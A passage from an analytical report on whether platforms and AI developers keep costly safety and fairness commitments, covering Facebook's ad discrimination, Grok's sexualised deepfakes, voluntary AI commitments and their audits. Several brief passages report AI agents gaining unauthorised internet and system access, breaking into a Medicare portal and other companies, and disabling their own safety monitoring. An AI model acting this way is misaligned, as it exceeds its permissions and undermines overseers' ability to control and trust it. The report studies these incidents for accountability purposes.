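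HUD had closed its inquiry by the time of this second test, so no regulator was checking whether Facebook kept the promise that the press had praised. This is about as close as the case comes to showing what publicity can do alone, and Facebook did not keep the promise. However, publicity also brought the next improvement, when Facebook temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding people by ethnic affinity within days of the second article.

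Fair housing groups sued Facebook in March 2018. A year later Facebook settled with them and other civil rights groups for nearly $5 million and agreed to make housing, job and credit advertisers use a separate system that did not let them target by age, sex or postcode. In 2017 Facebook had left these options in place and tried to catch people who misused them. Removing the options for these advertisers made that enforcement unnecessary.

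The New York Times had faced a similar problem with its printed adverts. After losing a Fair Housing Act case in 1989, it agreed to check housing adverts before publishing them. In 2016 its software was still rejecting phrases such as "no kids" and sending possible code words, such as "near churches", to a human reviewer. The checks prompted by the lawsuit had lasted 27 years, though a newspaper handles far fewer adverts than Facebook.

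### Why the adverts still reached different people

Removing the targeting options did not fix the second half of the process, in which Facebook decides who in the chosen audience sees an advert. In April 2019, weeks after the settlement, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) showed that this step could discriminate by itself.

Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advert. The winner depends on both the bid and how likely the person is to respond. Suppose an employer offers $1 for each click on a job advert, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best competing advert is worth 1.5 cents, every man sees the job advert and no woman does, even though the employer asked to reach both and some of the women would have applied.

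Ali and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and chose the same broad target audience for each. The audience that saw their adverts for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company adverts was 75% Black. The advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advert. If other advertisers bid more for women's attention, for example, an advert with a small budget will be shown mostly to men.

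A third source of bias was Facebook's "Lookalike" tool, which took an advertiser's list of existing customers and built a larger audience of similar people. After the 2019 settlement, Facebook gave housing, job and credit advertisers a version called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored details such as sex, age and postcode. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski et al., 2019) found that its audiences were nearly as skewed as before.

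Sapiezynski and colleagues tested for racial skew using lists of North Carolina voters. A Lookalike audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained 61% of the people on a large list of Black voters, but only 16% of those on a list of white voters. The skew in the special version was only slightly smaller. The researchers could see only the part of each audience that lived in North Carolina, so they called the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive.

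The new tool failed because the rest of a person's data can reveal what the company has removed. For example, a customer list might consist entirely of women, and 30% of women and 5% of men might follow a certain page. A tool with no data on sex would still detect that many of the customers follow the page, and would select other people who do. If half the population is women, about 86% of the people it selects would be women (30 ÷ 35). Removing the page from the data would achieve little, because Facebook has thousands of other clues to a person's sex.

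ProPublica had exposed the targeting menu with a single advert, but researchers needed many paid campaigns to find these faults. Ordinary users could not have noticed them, because they cannot see the adverts Facebook shows to other people.

### The system that the 2022 settlement required

HUD had reopened the matter in 2018 and charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. The case then passed to the Justice Department, which sued in June 2022 and settled within a week. Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build what it named the Variance Reduction System. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Meta took in about that much every 30 seconds in 2021, so the fine itself can't have persuaded it to change.

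The system starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's choices. Meta takes a sample of these people and works out how many are men and women. It doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates this from their surnames and where they live, and assigns someone to a racial group when the estimated probability is at least 50%. As the advert runs, Meta counts who sees it and measures the gap between this audience and the eligible one, which is called the variance. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive only 38% of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points.

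Meta then changes how it bids in the auction on the advertiser's behalf. If too many men are seeing the advert, it tries to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women, and it keeps measuring and adjusting as the advert runs. The system is designed not to use a person's sex or race directly when it sets a bid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, it has the same effect as one that uses sex or race directly.

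The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets out the targets the two sides agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance for sex had to be 10% or less in 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and the variance for estimated race had to be 10% or less in 81% of them. Under these targets, an advert whose eligible audience was split evenly between men and women could go to 600 men and 400 women and still pass, and nearly one advert in five could miss the limit for race by any amount.

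Meta also had to prove its results to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse. A judge would settle any dispute about what information Meta had to hand over. Guidehouse verified compliance by checking how Meta had sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, counted views and calculated the variance. For the first reporting period, Guidehouse itself also recalculated the variance of each housing advert. It delivered five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. About nine months had passed between Facebook's announcement of its first safeguard and ProPublica's discovery that it was not working. A similar breakdown in the new system should have shown up in Guidehouse's next report.

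*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, an independent study published in 2025, tested the system with real adverts. It found that the system reduced variance but made advertisers pay more for each person they reached, so the same budget showed a housing or job advert to fewer people. The researchers designed an alternative that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require the extra expense.

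They also found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views instead of people, so 1,000 views by women could mean 1,000 women or 200 women who each saw the advert five times. It also lets Meta close a gap by taking opportunities away. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen an advert, showing it to 400 of each removes the variance without reaching any more women. Finally, Meta could meet the targets by applying the system only to small advertisers. If 83 of 1,000 adverts came from the largest landlords, Meta could leave all 83 alone and still reach 91.7%, even if those adverts accounted for most of the views.

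Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts in the United States, which the settlement did not require. The company deserves some recognition for this, though the lawyers who had brought the housing cases could have brought more. It did less abroad. In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute concluded that Facebook was still discriminating by sex in delivering job adverts in the Netherlands, nearly six years after Ali and colleagues had described the problem.

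The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly whether the system has kept running since then, or how well. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets or open its records to Guidehouse. Researchers could find out whether the fix has lasted by buying adverts and measuring who sees them, as Ali and colleagues did. If it has, Meta will have kept up an expensive fix without a court order, which would be better evidence of self-correction than anything it did between 2016 and 2022.

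### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. A user could reply to a woman's picture telling Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

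The company's responses and the authorities' first steps came so close together that the dates matter.

| Date in 2026 | X and xAI | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | Warned users not to make illegal images | India ordered X to review Grok |
| 5 January | No new restriction | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gave X four days to explain itself |
| 9 January | Limited image generation to paying users | Ofcom's deadline expired |
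| 10–12 January | No new restriction | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | Limited image editing for all users | California announced an investigation |
| 16 January | No new restriction | California sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the Philippines blocked Grok |
| 26 January | No new restriction | The European Commission opened a formal investigation |

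X's first response left Grok unchanged and put the whole burden on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The 9 January limit reduced the number of people who could make the images and may have deterred some who did not want to use a traceable bank card, but paying customers could still use Grok to undress people in images.

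The third step was the first to change Grok for all users. Late on 14 January, xAI said it had limited image editing, as Reuters reported in *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced his investigation earlier that day; Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* reported it before 6 p.m. London time. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. Bonta also acknowledged the company's steps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), but still sent a cease and desist letter two days later, citing a state law on deepfake pornography that had been in force for two weeks.

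Journalists soon found that the restrictions did not fully work. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok again and got sexualised images even after telling it that the people pictured had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026). Some of these may have predated the restrictions, but guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The measures that X described to Ofcom concerned Grok's account on X, where the scandal had started. They were a surface fix because they did not address the closely related case of Grok's website.

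British law had a similar gap. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, although it was considering a case about age checks on that service. On the same day, Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one.

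### Where the Grok cases stand

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok within weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards. The blocks were the only measure in the affair that took effect immediately, but they also cut off everyone who used it for harmless purposes.

Ofcom's investigation was still open in the autumn. Ofcom's researchers had themselves tested Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), updated on 14 October, announces neither a fine nor a provisional finding. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

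The investigation did produce one quick repair, of a fault unrelated to the scandal. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information and discovered that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the part of its case about children without reaching a finding. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulation should usually work this way. The repair depended on evidence that no journalist could have compelled X to provide.

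The EU has been no faster. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Act already required X to assess the risks of Grok before adding it to the network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of sexual images of children as a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began, the Commission had not decided the case. Requiring a company to assess its own risks does little if it can leave out the risky product and nobody objects until afterwards.

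The scandal also helped bring about an EU ban, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they sell a system in Europe (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the first.

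### Whether publicity would have been enough

Someone who trusts public scrutiny could argue that it was mainly responsible for the fixes in both cases. Facebook promised to change its policy two weeks after ProPublica's article, and xAI limited Grok within about two weeks of the outcry. No court or regulator had ordered either change. HUD investigated Facebook only because of what journalists had reported, and the European and British cases against X have so far led to no penalties. On this view, the authorities acted late and took credit for fixes that the embarrassed companies would have completed anyway.

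The Grok case can't settle the argument, because publicity, deadlines, national blocks and investigations all arrived within a fortnight, and any of them could have prompted the restrictions of 14 January. The sequence slightly favours legal pressure as the explanation, since the restrictions became stronger as the legal threat grew, but public anger was growing too. A later disclosure by SpaceX, which had bought xAI, is more revealing. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but a sum of that size is hard to ignore when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

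Facebook's record is more damaging to the case for publicity, because the company had long periods in which it could have fully fixed the problem. It failed to stop one particular advert in the year after the first article. After Ali and colleagues published their findings, it had more than three years to correct its delivery system. Technical difficulty does not explain that delay very well, since Meta had a system ready for agreed targets about six months after the settlement. It may, however, have started work during the negotiations.

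The same period also suggests that legal threats are not always enough, because a slow one gives a company much the same reason to wait as fading news coverage does. HUD charged Facebook in March 2019 over the way it delivered adverts as well as over its targeting menu, but delivery changed only when Meta had to accept a numerical target, an outside reviewer and a judge who could enforce both.

Facebook might eventually have fixed its adverts on its own, and no sequence of events could rule that out. But the harm continues in the meantime. A family that missed out on a flat in 2018 gained nothing from a system built in 2023, and a girl whose altered picture spread across X in the first week of January could not get it back when Grok's settings changed the following week.

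## Whether AI companies keep safety commitments that cost them something

Facebook promised in 2017 to screen its housing adverts, and no regulator was checking when the screening failed. Frontier developers have since made much broader promises about how they will test, protect and release their models. Some of these promises require almost no sacrifice, but others could force a company to hold back a finished model while a rival sells one. Only a record of keeping the harder promises would show that companies can restrain themselves without a law.

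### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, such as bias or help with weapons and hacking. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

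According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies intended these promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House did not name anyone to decide when that had happened. It described the promises as only a first step towards binding obligations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' promises.

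The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. Gemma was much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, so Google could have released Gemma without testing it for bias and still have kept its word. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. That covered more models from small developers, but it would still have excluded Gemma, because Google had stronger models of its own.

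### Cheap promises and expensive ones

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no tests. A company passed a test if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents, came last with 13%.

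The table shows how many of the 16 companies passed some of the tests.

| Promise | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
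| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Joining a forum also took little effort, and all 16 met that commitment by belonging to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute examine their models directly, and only Google and Inflection had published good evidence that their safety teams had real authority or resources.

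The companies broadly did what was cheap or profitable, though cost does not explain every result. All of them could have afforded to help citizens understand AI, but that promise is so vague that it is hard to know what would have fulfilled it.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores they report total 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 17%.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model. Good security is expensive and customers cannot see it, so this is the result we would expect if companies neglect such work. However, some of the 11 mostly did not build models, so they had little to protect. Others may have had good security and sensibly kept it private.

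### What a compliance score measures

Wang and colleagues could credit a company only for what it had published, but apart from promising to report on their models, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence that they kept their promises. A company's score is therefore the share of its promises that it keeps, multiplied by the share of those kept promises for which it publishes evidence. A company that keeps 90% of its promises but documents only 60% of those scores 54%, the same as a company that keeps 54% and documents them all.

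The scores may therefore be too low for secretive companies, and they can also be too generous. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers decided to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. They also gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produced any. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the companies' average on any other promise.

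Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled by discussion. If the two had scored at random with the same average, they would have disagreed on about 240. The scores are reliable enough to distinguish OpenAI from Apple, but a gap of one or two tests between companies means little.

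Even a perfect score would not show that the White House had changed what a company did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 could meet the testing criterion without changing its plans. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to fulfill each part of it and what they would not have done otherwise. The 2023 commitments did not require such a report.

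In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, spread over four years. This was one of the most expensive promises of that summer and, unlike most of the White House commitments, it included a number. But outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it, because doing so required the company's records. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team.

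### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. Each policy had to set out the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

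By the month after the summit, 12 companies had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had not published one that METR counted. Writing a policy takes a company a few months of staff time, so 60% compliance is poor.

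The count also overstates xAI's compliance, because the company met the deadline with a draft that covered only unspecified future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six.

Publishing a policy was the easy part of the Seoul promise. The harder part is holding back a model that exceeds the company's own limit, and a company can show that it has done this only if outsiders can measure the limit and a model has exceeded it. A company whose models never reach the limit has not broken its promise, but it has not shown that it would keep it either. If the limit is vague, the company can always say that its models have not reached it.

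Companies can also disagree with their critics about when a promise applies. In March 2025 Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, which it described as experimental. It published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Google had also promised in the 2023 commitments to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". The critics had the better argument, because millions of people could use the model in March, but neither promise specified whether an experimental version counted or how soon a report had to appear.

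### Scoring developers year after year

Repeated scoring can show whether public pressure makes companies more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 among ten developers in 2023 to 58 among 14 in 2024, then fell to 40 among 13 in 2025.

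The rise in 2024 is good evidence for the value of scoring. The researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and many included facts they had never published. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had revised their questions and added companies such as xAI that disclosed very little. The 18-point drop may therefore exaggerate how much more secretive the industry became. But nothing in the 2025 results suggests that an industry that has become more open will stay that way.

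IBM scored 95 for disclosure in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask for such disclosures before they buy. It has disclosed nearly everything on the list and stayed in business, so the others cannot easily argue that openness is impossible. They might lose more by it than IBM does, though, since rivals would learn more from the details of a leading model.

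The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants AI development to slow down, tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their openness. It collects evidence on each company and asks a panel of experts to grade it. In its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and OpenAI got a D+. A year later both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and no other company got above a D overall. The panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

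The leading companies improved a little under public scoring, while most of the others stayed far behind. The grades depend partly on experts' opinions, and the institute has its own goals, but Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between the leaders and the rest. In their study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members may take safety more seriously, or they may just employ more people to write about it.

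### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made the best-known promise to accept a commercial cost for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards required for each level of danger in a model. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the required safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful models or delay the release until it had them.

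The policy did affect at least one product. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with stricter security and with filters for dangerous questions that sometimes blocked harmless ones too. Anthropic kept its commitment, but eight days before the release it had made the security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

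In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the guarantee. According to a statement that Thomas quotes, the company no longer saw the point of promises that bound it alone while "competitors are blazing ahead". When it published the new policy, Anthropic also argued that the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger level, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

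The argument about competitors has some force. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer, and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. But a developer in a race can make this argument at any time, including when its own model is the dangerous one. A promise to pause matters most to the public when competition is fierce, which is also when the company that made it will find this argument most persuasive.

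Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted slower growth, so Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left it "no choice". Still, the game between two rival developers, in which each gains by skipping safety work, fits both what happened and Anthropic's later behaviour. The Associated Press reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the most outspoken supporters of an industry-wide slowdown. A pause that binds every developer would harm Anthropic much less than one it took alone.

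In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs before release. The exception allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy in October 2024.

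Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival dropped to 70%, OpenAI could lower its rate again. The clause ensures that OpenAI never has the weakest safeguards, but it lets the company that does influence OpenAI's standard. The condition about severe harm should prevent a large reduction, although OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

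An exception stated in advance may still be better than an absolute promise that the company later abandons. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment is one of the few conditions in these policies that outsiders could catch a company breaking. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard because of a rival and didn't say so, it would have broken its word, and it couldn't excuse this by arguing about the science of testing.

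Competition can also weaken a company's safety process without any change to its written policy. According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests before release. None of the 30 tests that Wang and colleagues used would have detected this, because a company can report that it tested a model whether the testing took three days or three months.

### OpenAI's pauses

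The best evidence that a leading developer will give something up for safety is OpenAI's conduct after the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A month later a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, by its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns, the Associated Press reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

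No court or regulator had ordered either pause, and OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop, so competition does not always make restraint impossible. The pauses were also costly, because a company that stops its most advanced work leaves very expensive computers and researchers underused.

The pauses were short, though. The September pause lasted 11 days, and the August one affected only part of OpenAI's training. Even pauses this short could be a real sacrifice if a few weeks might decide the race, but a company with a comfortable lead would lose little from them. The pauses do not show what OpenAI would do if a problem took six months to solve.

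OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Duball reports that it faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. In a national poll taken as the September pause began, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's leaders were also about to meet the president. The threat-of-law theory predicts a pause under these conditions, but the fault was serious enough that a careful company might have paused anyway.

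Since then, OpenAI has begun training its frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for ways out of the test environment. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. It reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release.

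These changes do more than restore the old arrangements after each pause, and they address related faults as well as the one that caused the trouble. But OpenAI writes the safety cases and conducts the reviews itself. There would be good evidence that the reviews work if one delayed a model that OpenAI badly wanted to sell and the company published enough for outsiders to see why. If every review ended in approval, that could mean either that the models were safe or that the reviewers had no power to stop them.

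### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's count in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies hardly ever report their own incidents, so this disclosure is unusual. It is also legally risky for OpenAI, because the company is already being sued and every published case may help the plaintiffs.

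Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so customers and other developers often learned of them months later. The most serious delay was in Australia, where one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

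The Australian government waited more than 45 days to hear about a breach of its own system. Until then, it could not check what the agent had seen or look for the same weakness elsewhere. By comparison, CERT usually gave software companies 45 days before publishing a flaw.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments. It passed Wang and colleagues' test for this promise because it had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, but that agreement gave Australia no right to a warning. The promise also had no deadline, so OpenAI could argue that it had kept it. A useful version would specify whom a company must tell and how soon. For instance, a company could promise that within three days of finding out that its models had entered a system without permission, it would notify the system's owner. Anthropic would then have had to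 tell the three companies that its models broke into, but the three days would not have begun until it searched its records, months after the break-ins. Companies would therefore also need to promise to check for break-ins.

According to a New York Times report described by Duball and based on company emails, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident and were ignored. Executives reportedly wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI failed five tests, including one on whether it empowered its trust and safety teams. That test measured only what the company had published, and one incident cannot validate it. But the incident is a reason to take a missing disclosure seriously, even from the company with the highest score.

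### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Amodei of Anthropic. Zuckerberg had proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the same lunch as the signatories, but neither company signed.

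Each company promised four layers of control, described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company would monitor its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked and that the company fixed any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator would also check the controls. A committee of independent directors would receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company acted on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

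The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties or timetable. The Associated Press points out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to. For example, by signing, Brockman committed OpenAI to outside testing, which it had also promised in 2023. The new element is the chain of reporting from the engineers to the auditor and the board, which should make it harder for executives to ignore a warning like the one OpenAI's staff reportedly gave.

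In December the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on dates with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table pairs each date with evidence that would show a company had kept the promise in substance.

| Promise | Date | Evidence that the company had kept it |
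|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Published limits that outsiders can measure, and a record of what the company did when a model exceeded one |
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | A written power to stop training or a release, and a record of how managers answered the team's objections |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | A published scope, access to unreleased models, and findings that the company cannot suppress |
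| Independent board committee | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Repairs that the committee ordered and the auditor later confirmed |

A company could meet every date without producing any of the evidence in the last column. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and never let the auditor finish, because, as Stan notes, the work has no completion deadline. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. If nothing would happen, the deadlines are not binding in practice. The dates still improve on the September text, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired.

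A more serious weakness is that auditors under the accord assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose one developer designs its monitoring to catch 95% of its models' attempts to enter other systems, and another aims for 50%. If the monitoring works as designed, both developers pass. The minimum standards due in January could solve this, but only if they are the same for every company and high enough to exclude the weaker design.

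Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Independent directors may not be much of a safeguard either. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The auditors may still be honest and the committees useful, but a favourable report will be more convincing if the auditor has previously published an unfavourable one.

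The government might supply the pressure that the accord lacks. Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. But the administration opposes the legislation that would give such a board power over the companies, and it has close ties to the people it would oversee. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. The board could still treat donors impartially, but the public would need some evidence that it did.

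The six signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Biden administration also presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards law. In 2023 the companies promised to test their most powerful models for bias and report on its effects, whereas the dangers named in the accord are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A developer could therefore keep every promise it made in September even if its model played down women's illnesses exactly as Gemma did.

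Microsoft did not sign the accord, but in December it signed a broader British statement, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse reports that the ten principles include fairness, human dignity, protection of the environment and AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

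Most of these principles are too general for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. A promise to protect the environment, for instance, could be checked only if it set a limit on something measurable, such as a data centre's emissions or water use. The principle that people must always stay in control of AI systems is easier to test, because a single clear failure would breach it. In October, six weeks before the signing, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). If the signatories meant "always" literally, OpenAI would have broken the principle before it signed.

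## How well binding rules on AI have worked

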